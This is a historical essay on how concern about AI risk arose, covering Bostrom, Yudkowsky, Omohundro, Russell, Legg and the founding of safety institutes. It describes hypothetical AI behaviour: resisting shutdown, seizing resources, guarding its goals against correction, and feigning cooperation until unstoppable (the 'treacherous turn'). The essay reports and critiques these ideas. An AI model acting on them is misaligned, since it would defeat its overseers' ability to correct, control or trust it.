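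Bostrom published the paperclip example in 2003, in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In it, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, because more material means more paperclips. It also has a reason to stop anyone from interfering, since that would reduce its output. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory, by contrast, could halt production as soon as he understood the problem. Steve Omohundro later explained more generally why machines with very different goals would resist shutdown and gather resources.

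Bostrom later argued that telling the machine to stop after a million paperclips might not work, because it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly. Each recount would slightly raise the probability that it had succeeded, so the machine might turn the planet into counting equipment.

The reply works only if the machine cares about every tiny gain in probability. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, don't obviously behave like this. A reader who called himself Roko made the same objection under Yudkowsky's 2008 post. He thought it dangerous to commit to building a superintelligence that maximises a formula, and wanted to keep other designs open. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't think humans were maximisers either, but that his insight still stood. The objection seriously weakens the idea that any intelligent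 machine would behave like the paperclip maker, but it does less to weaken the claim that people could build one that did.

The example also assumes that a machine could be brilliant and still have no goal except making paperclips. Bostrom later named this assumption the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill helps a machine achieve its goal, whatever that is, but gives it no reason to adopt a different one. Yudkowsky had reached much the same conclusion in 2002, when he gave up his belief that a smarter mind would be morally better.

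Some philosophers think that a fully rational being would recognise what is right and want to do it. They can object that Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out an important part of reason. But a machine could be dangerous with only the skills he included, so the objection offers little reassurance. The more serious limitation is that the thesis only covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The likelihood of a bad combination depends on how engineers build and train real systems, and neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky had much evidence about that likelihood.

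### Blogs, recruits and effective altruists

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers with a book about rationality. The planned book seems to have become the long series of posts known as the Sequences, most of which he wrote for Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. He finished the series in April 2009, two months after launching LessWrong.

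Hanson, who taught economics at George Mason University and was a research associate of Bostrom's institute, was also the first prominent sceptic to argue with Yudkowsky at length. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, debated whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson thought progress would be more gradual and would come from many places. This was the main argument inside the movement at the time, and Yudkowsky's institute later published it as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

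The blogs helped the institute recruit. In its review of 2009, the institute described LessWrong as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment", and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. Several of its larger donors found it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky began to publish in 2010.

Effective altruists took longer to be persuaded. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the new movement, looked at the institute in 2011. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky spoke to the staff and then corresponded with Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's donors. Timelines notes that Dario Amodei was on the phone call that began the correspondence. Amodei, a physicist by training and later the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had therefore come across the institute's case before he started working in AI.

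In May 2012 Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He doubted that its work would make AI safer, and suggested that people could build AI as a tool that gives answers without acting on them. He also complained that the institute had few impressive endorsements and little to show for its staff's high opinion of their own reasoning.

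### Was it amateur speculation?

Many critics made Karnofsky's complaints less politely. Yudkowsky had no formal training in AI, and his own institute published his best-known papers. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* opens with a joke that the text should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, followed by a note that the insight had taken two days. He considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete. The institute's administration was also weak. In 2009, two former employees stole $118,803 from the institute.

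The institute's defenders can reply that no university department then paid anyone to do this work. Its early finances support that reply. In November 2002 the Atkinses ran into money trouble and stopped paying Yudkowsky. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) told supporters that an earlier donor had covered the next four months, and that matching his old pay and housing would cost about $32,000 a year. He thought most big foundations were a hopeless prospect because they were run by committees "whose members are afraid of looking foolish to each other". This was a guess, and he listed no rejections.

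The reply is right about salaries but goes too far if it means that academics couldn't work on the subject. Bostrom held university posts when he wrote his 2002 and 2003 papers. Richard Posner, a federal judge who taught law at the University of Chicago, discussed the risks of general AI in a 2004 book, apparently without drawing on either Bostrom or Yudkowsky. In 2005 the main American AI association held a symposium on machine ethics, the study of how to give machines moral principles. That year Oxford also opened an institute for such questions, although a donor paid for it.

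The Singularity Institute remained short of money. By late 2005 it had a director, an advocacy director and at least two researchers. A fundraiser that winter brought in $100,000, which Peter Thiel matched. Max More, a founder of the Extropians, recalled in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter that his own group had come too early, "before Silicon Valley gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement".

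A lack of funding explains why a self-taught writer did the work, but it doesn't make the work good. It is fair to call the institute's engineering "amateur". The institute planned to build a superintelligence by 2010 but produced no working AI, and the programming language it began in 2001 lasted two years. The AI developer Ben Goertzel became its director of research in 2007 and led its work on OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. He stepped down in 2010 after the institute had lost interest in the project.

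The charge is weaker against the arguments about goals, because anyone can check those without knowing who wrote them. Some insiders took them seriously. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig discussed Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in the 2009 edition of their textbook, before the rise of deep learning and five years before *Superintelligence*.

"Speculation" is also accurate, since there was no system to test these claims on. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could therefore reason about an idealised machine that pursues one goal perfectly, but they had no way to find out how closely real AI would resemble it.

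## What did working AI researchers do about the danger before 2014?

Judged by dates alone, AI researchers have a good claim to have started the technical field, though the claim looks weaker given which danger they had in mind, where they got the idea and how much research they did on it. In 1994, six years before the Singularity Institute opened, two computer scientists published a method for making software agents safe. The best-known account of why a machine might resist being switched off came from a former computer science professor. Stuart Russell asked in the first edition of his textbook what would happen if AI succeeded.

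### A First Law for software

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington asked how a programmer could turn that law into something a computer could check. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

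Their examples were modest. A robot told to fill a pothole fills it, then leaves the steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent told to get a disk below 90% full deletes irreplaceable files that had no backup. Like Wiener's bottle factory, both follow their instructions and cause damage that nobody had thought to forbid.

Weld and Etzioni worked on planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. They added two kinds of rule. Under a "dont-disturb" rule, a condition that holds for an object at the start must still hold for that object after every step of the plan. The agent doesn't have to repair existing violations, so it can obey all of these rules by changing nothing, which means they can never contradict one another. A weaker "restore" rule lets the agent break a condition during the plan, as long as the condition holds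 again by the end. Dont-disturb rules override the user's orders, and the user's orders override restore rules.

Before the planner adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb rule. If it finds a conflict, it has four options. It can establish that the effect was already true at the start, so nothing changes. If the harm happens only in certain circumstances, it can prevent those circumstances. It can add a step that makes the effect harmless. Otherwise it must drop the action and look for another. Suppose the rule is never to delete a file that isn't on tape. The file exists and deletion always removes it, so the first two options fail. The agent can copy the file to tape first or find something else to delete, and if neither is possible it should refuse the request.

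All of this assumed an agent with complete and correct information, in a world where nothing changed unless the agent changed it. An agent also has to use up some resources to do its job, as a cook has to break eggs to make an omelette, and Weld and Etzioni couldn't say how much was too much. They doubted that anyone could formalise the second half of Asimov's law. An agent that tried to prevent every harm might spend all its time looking for danger, and they suspected that users would find it extremely annoying.

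Weld and Etzioni's paper was real safety research by AI researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included harmful side effects among its five problems 22 years later. But Weld and Etzioni drew on Asimov, the literature on planning and an engineering survey of software safety, and they didn't discuss superintelligence or cite Good or Wiener. Etzioni later became one of the better-known sceptics about superintelligence. The paper is therefore good evidence that AI researchers started the field if AI safety covers any research on stopping AI from doing harm, but much weaker evidence if it means research on controlling machines more capable than people.

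### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro's work was directly about such machines. He had taught computer science at the University of Illinois and worked on machine vision and lip-reading. In March 2008 he spoke in Memphis at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual task. The previous speaker had discussed military robots and suggested that some listeners might have preferred chess machines. Omohundro replied, according to the transcript (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), that even a chess robot would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful. Without that care, he said, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

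Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether engineers built it from neural networks or logical rules. A powerful system could rewrite its own software. A better way of learning would help it pursue its goal from then on, so it has a reason to improve itself. But a careless rewrite could change its goal, and a system that values books might end up burning them. So it also has a reason to study itself closely, state its goal explicitly and protect that goal from change.

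He expected the explicit goal to take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. He relied on a theorem from economics that an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some such score. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in circles. Competition and natural selection remove only the mistakes that somebody is currently exploiting, but a machine that can inspect its own design could look for all its mistakes and remove them in advance.

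The last two conclusions are the most famous. The robot will act to prevent being switched off, because it would then win no more games, a terrible outcome by its own scoring. It also has a reason to acquire more space, time, energy and matter, because these would help with almost any goal. Unless its goal includes people's welfare, it has no reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

Omohundro (2007) called these tendencies "drives" in the abstract of the written version, *The Basic AI Drives*, and explained that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Burden and colleagues note that Bostrom later developed the idea under the name "instrumental convergence", because very different final goals converge on the same useful means.

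Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that by this reasoning we should fear simple chess algorithms. An ordinary chess program searches through board positions, which don't include its power switch, so its search will never lead it to defend the switch. Omohundro invited the objection by claiming that his argument covered every system discussed at the conference. But he also limited it to "sufficiently powerful" systems that can predict the effects of their actions in the world, which a chess program can't do.

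The economic argument has a bigger gap. The theorem requires an agent's preferences to be consistent but doesn't restrict what they are about. A robot could prefer to play well until somebody presses the switch and then to stop. Those preferences are consistent, and nobody could exploit them. Omohundro's conclusions follow for a robot that wants to win as many games as possible over the whole future, but he didn't show that engineers would build one. His phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" allows for other designs. He was pessimistic only about restraints added to a machine that already had the wrong goal. For example, if designers made it feel sick at the thought of changing its own code, it might build another machine to do the work.

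Omohundro was an insider by training, but the paper had close links to the movement. Ben Goertzel, then director of research at the Singularity Institute, co-edited the conference volume. Omohundro wrote that Yudkowsky had called for friendly AI and that achieving it would require a science of "utility engineering". He also credited Carl Shulman, from the same circle, with an exception to his rule about protecting goals: a machine might deliberately adopt a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, in order to deter attackers. Bostrom's paperclip maker had behaved much like the chess robot five years earlier, but Omohundro generalized the argument and explained the reasoning behind it.

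### Legg's thesis

Three months after the Memphis talk, Shane Legg defended his doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), in Lugano, Switzerland. His advisers were Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber (USI's announcement, *Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008). The thesis was about AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect general-purpose agent, which combines an ideal method for predicting sequences with the theory of how to choose actions. No computer can run AIXI, so Legg also studied the limits that real programs face when approximating it.

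He wrote in the conclusion, which *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes, that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power" and that careful preparation might avert disaster.

Legg was blunter in 2011, when the LessWrong user Alexander Kruel emailed him some questions. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

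But Legg had doubts about the kind of work the Singularity Institute was doing. He saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because it is hard to make something safe before anyone knows how it will work. He thought researchers could usefully settle some theoretical questions, but that any abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of general AI. On this view, building general AI was hard to separate from making it safe, and by then Legg had co-founded DeepMind. He also feared that when mainstream researchers did start to worry, companies or governments might secretly panic, which could lead to an arms race.

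Legg is the best example of an early insider, since he was trained in the theory of learning machines and ranked AI above every other danger. By the end of his doctorate, however, the Singularity Institute's Canadian arm had awarded him a $10,000 prize, so he had already had contact with the movement. The prize doesn't show where he first came across the idea that AI could be dangerous.

### The profession looks into it

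In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American body for AI researchers, set up a panel on long-term AI futures. The AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. The panel of about two dozen researchers, including Etzioni and Andrew Ng, met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

David McAllester, a professor in Chicago whose work had influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, led the group on long-term control. He believed machines would eventually be able to redesign themselves, possibly within a couple of decades, and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

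Most of the panel disagreed. Its interim report was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale, but it recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) gives a harsher summary, which omits this recommendation and reports the panel's main conclusion as being that the technology was too far off to be of present concern. According to the notes, there had been little organised study of the risks. Besides the panel, they mention a US Air Force programme for testing autonomous systems, occasional discussions "in broad brushstrokes" at the society for artificial general intelligence, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which was trying to turn the subject into technical research but was still at an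 early stage.

Horvitz had mixed feelings. In a radio interview that Alexander quotes, Horvitz compared the idea of a virtual receptionist taking over the world to a kite evolving into a 747. He also said the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small. The reporter added that Horvitz and his colleagues had been asking how to design an emergency off switch for a computer that can redesign itself.

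### How Russell changed his mind

Stuart Russell traces his interest to David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, which he read soon after moving to Berkeley. In it, a young scholar asks a panel of quarrelling literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, recalls thinking that someone should ask the leaders of AI a similar question, "What if you succeed?" He and Peter Norvig made it the title of the last section of their 1995 textbook, but came to no firm conclusion. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and got the impression that most of the field wasn't interested in the long-term effects of success.

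Later editions of the textbook expressed more concern about AI. In the 2003 edition, the chapter *Philosophical Foundations* listed the end of the human race among six risks from AI. It also argued that researchers would have a moral duty to redirect their work if AI was likely to do more harm than good.

The next edition, published in late 2009, gave this risk three and a half pages, several times as much as any of the others. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reprints the main passages, which give three reasons why AI might be more dangerous than ordinary software. It might misjudge the situation, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and retaliates. Its designers might choose the wrong goal. For example, an AI that has to minimise human suffering could decide to kill everyone, since people suffer even in paradise. Or it might develop unintended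 behaviour as it learns, which Russell and Norvig considered the most serious of the three. They also warned against giving a machine fixed values, because a very powerful AI built in 1800 with the morals of the day would now be fighting to bring back slavery.

Russell and Norvig relied heavily on others for this material, including Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro. They also credited Marvin Minsky with the story of a program that takes over all the Earth's resources to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky had discussed a version of that story in 2001. If the story was Minsky's, as Russell and Norvig suggest, one of the movement's standard examples came from a founder of AI.

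Russell writes that many people had begun to take the possibility seriously by the time of this edition, but that they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". His account is strong evidence because he was there and had good reason to give his own field more credit.

By 2013 he had concluded that this might be the most important question facing humanity. That year he organised a panel on the impact of AI at IJCAI, a leading international AI conference. He invited three computer scientists, Henry Kautz, Joanna Bryson and Sebastian Thrun, along with Anders Sandberg from Bostrom's institute. In November he presented his ideas to a lay audience for the first time, speaking to mostly retired people at an art gallery in south London. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including a catastrophe that kills everyone, a cure for ageing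 and a visit from aliens. He picked superintelligent AI, partly because it could help with most of the others. Then he asked them to imagine aliens announcing that they would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He said there would be pandemonium, yet people were hardly reacting to the prospect of superintelligent machines.

Russell also said in a 2023 podcast, quoted in AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, that for the "last 10 years or so" he had been asking himself what would happen if the field succeeded. He seems to have raised the question early but not become seriously worried until about 2013.

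According to GiveWell's notes, Russell had several explanations for his colleagues' lack of interest. For years the subject had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community, most of whom lacked strong technical credentials. Researchers who had devoted their careers to the benefits of AI tended to take any warning as an attack by people who feared technology. Work on distant risks would also take time away from their own projects, and nobody had a framework for studying the problem rigorously. To create one, Russell suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two. If his first explanation is right, the amateurs who kept the subject alive may also have made it harder for professionals to take up.

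### Kruel's emails

From 2011 onwards, Kruel wrote to Legg and many other experts with questions for what he called an "informal interview for a community blog". AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 experts in all. Twenty gave a full set of dates for AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Their median answers were a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070.

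Most of them found it implausible that such a machine would wipe out humanity. Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, put the probability at "Zero" and called the idea "ludicrous". Others said less than 1%, or close to it. Michael Dyer, an exception, was certain that people would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" kept some of them around. As in the 1960s, many researchers expected human-level AI within decades and weren't worried about it.

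William Uther, one of the sceptics, came very close to Wiener's argument. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, he said he thought AI would cause problems less like *The Terminator* and more like "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which he found less worrying because the machine wouldn't be trying to hurt anyone. Wiener had used the same story as a warning, and a LessWrong reader replied to Uther that such an AI could still go horribly wrong.

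These interviews are a poor survey. Kruel chose whom to ask, and not everyone who answered worked on AI. According to *Interview series on risks from AI*, the respondents included the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The wording was also a problem, since one version asked about extinction from "badly done AI", which Kruel defined as a self-modifying system "that is not provably non-dangerous". In a comment on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, a reader complained that the questions seemed loaded and might make researchers less receptive to serious arguments.

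Still, the answers fit what others found at the time. In a May 2011 conversation that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited for publication, Jaan Tallinn said that the AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". He credited the Singularity Institute with bringing the problem to his attention.

### Sorting Alexander's list

The strongest evidence for the opposite view is Scott Alexander's list of May 2015, which names ten living researchers as well as Turing and Good. Alexander included both people who expected a near-term singularity and people who feared one, so the table shows whether each researcher called superintelligence dangerous or only expected it. It also shows whether there is any record of how they came to the idea.

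| Researcher | Dangerous, or only expected? | How they came to the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Dangerous | Raised the question himself; credits Omohundro and Bostrom with the argument about goals |
| David McAllester | Dangerous | No record; uses the movement's term "friendly AI" |
| Shane Legg | Dangerous | No record; won a Singularity Institute prize |
| Steve Omohundro | Dangerous | No record; cites Yudkowsky |
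| Murray Shanahan | Doubtful | No record |
| Richard Sutton | Doubtful | No record |
| Marcus Hutter | Doubtful | No record |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Doubtful | No record |
| Andrew Davison | Doubtful | Books such as Ray Kurzweil's, and progress in his own field |
| Hans Moravec | Expected, and welcomed | No record; wrote about it before the movement existed |

Four of the ten clearly called superintelligence dangerous, one looked forward to it, and the positions of the other five are unclear. Shanahan and Sutton come closest to joining the first four, and counting them would make six. Alexander's only quotation for Shanahan is a bookseller's description of a forthcoming book, which mentions both an "existential threat" and an "existential opportunity". Sutton said that superintelligent machines would not be under our control and that enslaving them would turn them into adversaries. He wanted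 laws and institutions to make sure things worked out well, but accepted that ordinary humans would become less important.

In the other three doubtful cases, the researchers mostly made predictions. Hutter thought a society of competing digital minds might sharply reduce the value of an individual life. Schmidhuber expected an intelligence explosion within decades and, when asked about Russell's concerns, said they "seem reasonable". Davison described himself as "definitely not in the super-optimistic camp".

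The second question is harder to answer, because only Russell and Davison left clear accounts of how they came to the idea, and both are mixed. Even Kurzweil is a borderline outsider, because he had built machines that read printed text before he became famous as a futurist. Moravec published *Mind Children*, his book about robots that succeed humanity, in 1988, so he can't have got the idea from the Extropians or the Singularity Institute. McAllester, Legg and Omohundro all had some contact with the movement or its vocabulary, but we can't tell from that who influenced whom. We have no evidence about the remaining four.

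These ten witnesses are also not all independent. Hutter and Schmidhuber were Legg's advisers. Alexander thanked people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, another group concerned about AI risk, for help and suggestions. The institute then promoted the result in Krakovna (2015), *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. Some of the evidence is also too late to show who came first. Sutton's remarks come from a talk at the institute's conference, Shanahan's book had not yet appeared, and Schmidhuber was responding to Russell.

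Very few of the ten had done any safety research by 2014. Omohundro had, and one could add Schmidhuber for his Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is good by its original goals. He suggested it as a way to set an AI on the right path, but warned that other people would give their machines different goals and that the machines would compete. McAllester had led a discussion group, Legg had discussed the danger in the conclusion to a thesis on another subject, and Russell had written part of a textbook chapter and organised a panel. The list doesn't include Weld and Etzioni, who had worked out how to make an agent refuse a harmful order.

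## How did physicists, philosophers and public figures make the subject respectable?

Stuart Russell thought his colleagues ignored the danger partly because most people who talked about it lacked technical credentials. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, had noticed the same problem from within the movement. He came across Yudkowsky's writing in 2007 or 2008, and in March 2009 the two men talked for four hours in a Californian café. Tallinn left convinced that he should take the argument seriously, although Yudkowsky belonged to neither industry nor academia. But Peter Thiel was almost the only influential person listening. In a January 2015 talk, Tallinn recalled that the arguments had "needed reputational support" to persuade people who judge an argument by its source.

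As a programmer, he held that if an argument is precise enough to turn into code, it doesn't matter who makes it. He didn't think much of judging arguments by reputation, but he went looking for people with strong reputations anyway.

### The Cambridge centre

In the summer of 2011 Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge. When Price asked what he was working on, Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price (2013) wrote in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that he already knew about Good's intelligence explosion but had never met anyone who found it so pressing. He was impressed that the worry came from someone with a long career in software, although Tallinn had got the argument from a writer without one.

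Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society. Rees had published *Our Final Century*, a book about catastrophic risks, in 2003, though he wrote mostly about biotechnology. In November 2012 the three announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which would study threats from AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. AI got much of the attention. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012), a news report, opened with the question of whether computers could "take over the world".

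Price said that he had no great expertise in AI, and he argued from biology. He argued that human intelligence evolved under tight limits, including the size of a skull that can pass through the birth canal, and that a machine would be free of them. He challenged anyone who thought machines would stop short of human ability to name a step that evolution had taken and no machine could. This is a good reply to the claim that human-level AI is impossible, but it doesn't show when such a machine will arrive or how it will behave. Price admitted that he hadn't seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi.

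In the University of Cambridge's announcement, he said it would add to the danger if serious researchers avoided studying these risks because they sounded like science fiction. He asked what better place there was than Cambridge to give the risks "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve".

At first the centre had little except respectability. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a progress report from 2013, the founders announced the centre before they had a physical home or long-term funding for it. Tallinn paid the start-up costs, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford lent a manager and helped to write the first grant application. But the advisory board soon included Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers. Tallinn liked to joke that the centre's main contribution was to answer the question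 "existential risks? says who?"

### The Future of Life Institute and the Hawking article

In May 2014 Tallinn helped to found a second organisation, the Future of Life Institute, which launched at MIT. The other founders were Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychology researcher. None of the five was an established AI researcher, though Krakovna's field, statistics, is close to machine learning. The launch panel had no AI researcher either. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) lists a panel of two geneticists, a researcher on the effects of technology, the physicist Frank Wilczek and Tallinn, chaired by the actor Alan Alda.

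That spring Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek had published an article about the risks of AI, using the new film *Transcendence* as their starting point. The best-known version, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, names only Hawking in its headline. The four argued that no physical law prevents particles from computing better than a human brain, and cited Good on the intelligence explosion. They said the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

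The four scientists complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside four non-profit institutes, namely the two new ones, Bostrom's and MIRI. They weren't neutral, since Tegmark was a founder of one of these institutes and he, Hawking and Russell all advised the Cambridge centre, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted when it publicised the article.

Newspapers and websites treated the article as Hawking's. A typical headline was TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*. But one of the article's most memorable passages almost certainly came from Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. It asks readers to imagine aliens sending word that they will arrive in a few decades, and people replying only that they will leave the lights on. Russell had used the same example in his London talk the previous November.

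Hawking went further on his own. In December 2014 he told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

### *Superintelligence* and Musk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Much of it develops ideas that he, Yudkowsky and Omohundro had already published, but Bostrom also worked on the weak step in Good's argument, the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

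rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The effort grows slowly as long as people do the work, but once the system does most of it, the effort grows with the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and intelligence grows linearly.

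The formula therefore shows what an explosion depends on, but not whether one will happen. Bostrom thought recalcitrance could be low near the human level, for example if programmers were missing only one important insight, or if the system could improve just by running on more computers. He judged a rapid takeoff more likely than a slow one. In a rapid takeoff, the leading project might get so far ahead that its machine could decide the future alone.

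Bostrom also argued that testing might give false comfort. A machine that had bad goals and understood its situation would have good reason to cooperate while it was weak, because people would shut it down if it misbehaved. It would act on its real goals only once nobody could stop it, a change he called the "treacherous turn". He therefore put little long-term trust in confining a machine or setting traps to detect bad behaviour, and thought the lasting solution was to give it the right motives. Good behaviour would be only weak evidence against his theory, because a safe machine and a patient, dangerous one would behave the same way while they were weak.

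Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At MIT that October, he said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". Musk had invested in DeepMind, but he wasn't an AI researcher.

These warnings reached far more people than any of the movement's earlier writing. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020), a study of Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018, found that people mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the last quarter of 2014. This timing fits Musk's October speech and Hawking's interview better than the publication of Bostrom's book. But Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, described the book as growing more popular throughout 2015, and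 *The New Yorker* ran a long article about Bostrom that November.

Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* credits Tegmark with all this and presents Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates as responding to his initiative. This overstates Tegmark's role, at least in Musk's case, since Musk's message in August recommended Bostrom's book.

### Puerto Rico

In early January 2015, about 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference on the future of AI. Wiblin and Harris (2022), introducing a podcast interview with Tegmark, trace the conference to his decision on 1 January 2015 to stop complaining about problems he wasn't trying to fix. But the conference opened the next day, so he must have made the decision earlier.

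Tallinn and the two new organisations supplied the money and did much of the organising. They invited no journalists, and nobody could repeat others' remarks without permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven people on the scientific organising committee, nine of whom worked in AI. These nine included Russell, his co-author Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz and DeepMind's three founders: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The other two were Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Tallinn told the audience that DeepMind had been "instrumental" in organising the event.

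The programme gave a lot of time to less alarming subjects, including jobs, the law and when human-level AI might arrive. Russell spoke about the long-term future on the first morning, but the main discussion of superintelligence took up one afternoon, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Musk and Tallinn spoke, along with Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 AAAI panel that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky then sat on a panel with Legg, Murray Shanahan and Vernor Vinge.

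In his talk, Tallinn criticised both sides. He told the safety organisations to write code and build formal models, because people often mistook their arguments for "post-modernist babbling". He told the AI researchers to drop the dozen or so weak objections that their colleagues kept repeating.

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review* reports that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that "essentially everyone" there had signed an open letter by the end. Tegmark's *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015) adds that most of the AI researchers present thought machines would probably match people at all cognitive tasks within their lifetime. Neither report is strong evidence about the profession as a whole, because the organisers chose whom to invite. The significance of the signatures also depends on what people agreed to by signing.

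### What the open letter said

The letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) asked its signatories to accept very little. It says that AI is advancing and could bring huge benefits, and recommends research on how to get them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and it doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence.

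Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in deep learning, signed. So did DeepMind's founders, the presidents of two major AI associations, and Ilya Sutskever, who was then at Google and would soon co-found OpenAI. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who had tried to program Asimov's First Law in 1994, also signed.

*AI Magazine* printed the letter (2015) and listed the earliest signers in what it said was the order of signing. Nearly all of the first 35 came from AI research or AI companies. Tallinn comes next, followed by Musk. Hawking is 46th, and Yudkowsky, who had worked on the problem longest, is 48th. Because the names are grouped by profession, it seems more likely that somebody arranged the list to put the best-qualified people first. Thousands of others signed later, including artists and filmmakers, so the total of more than 11,000 signatures is weak evidence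 of expert opinion.

The journal lists the first ten signers as the letter's authors. But the letter shares much of its wording with a longer document of the same title by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), who say the letter was based on it. Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Bostrom's institute who had worked at Google and Intel. János Kramár of the Future of Life Institute and Richard Mallah, an AI researcher in industry, had a large part in the first draft. Hassabis, Horvitz and other AI researchers commented on it, as did Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI.

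The longer document is much more specific. It begins with near-term questions, such as which jobs machines will take over, who is liable when a self-driving car crashes and whether autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war. It then divides the technical work into four parts:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its specification.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't do something unwanted.
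- Security means keeping attackers from manipulating the system.
- Control means letting people correct a system after it has started to run.

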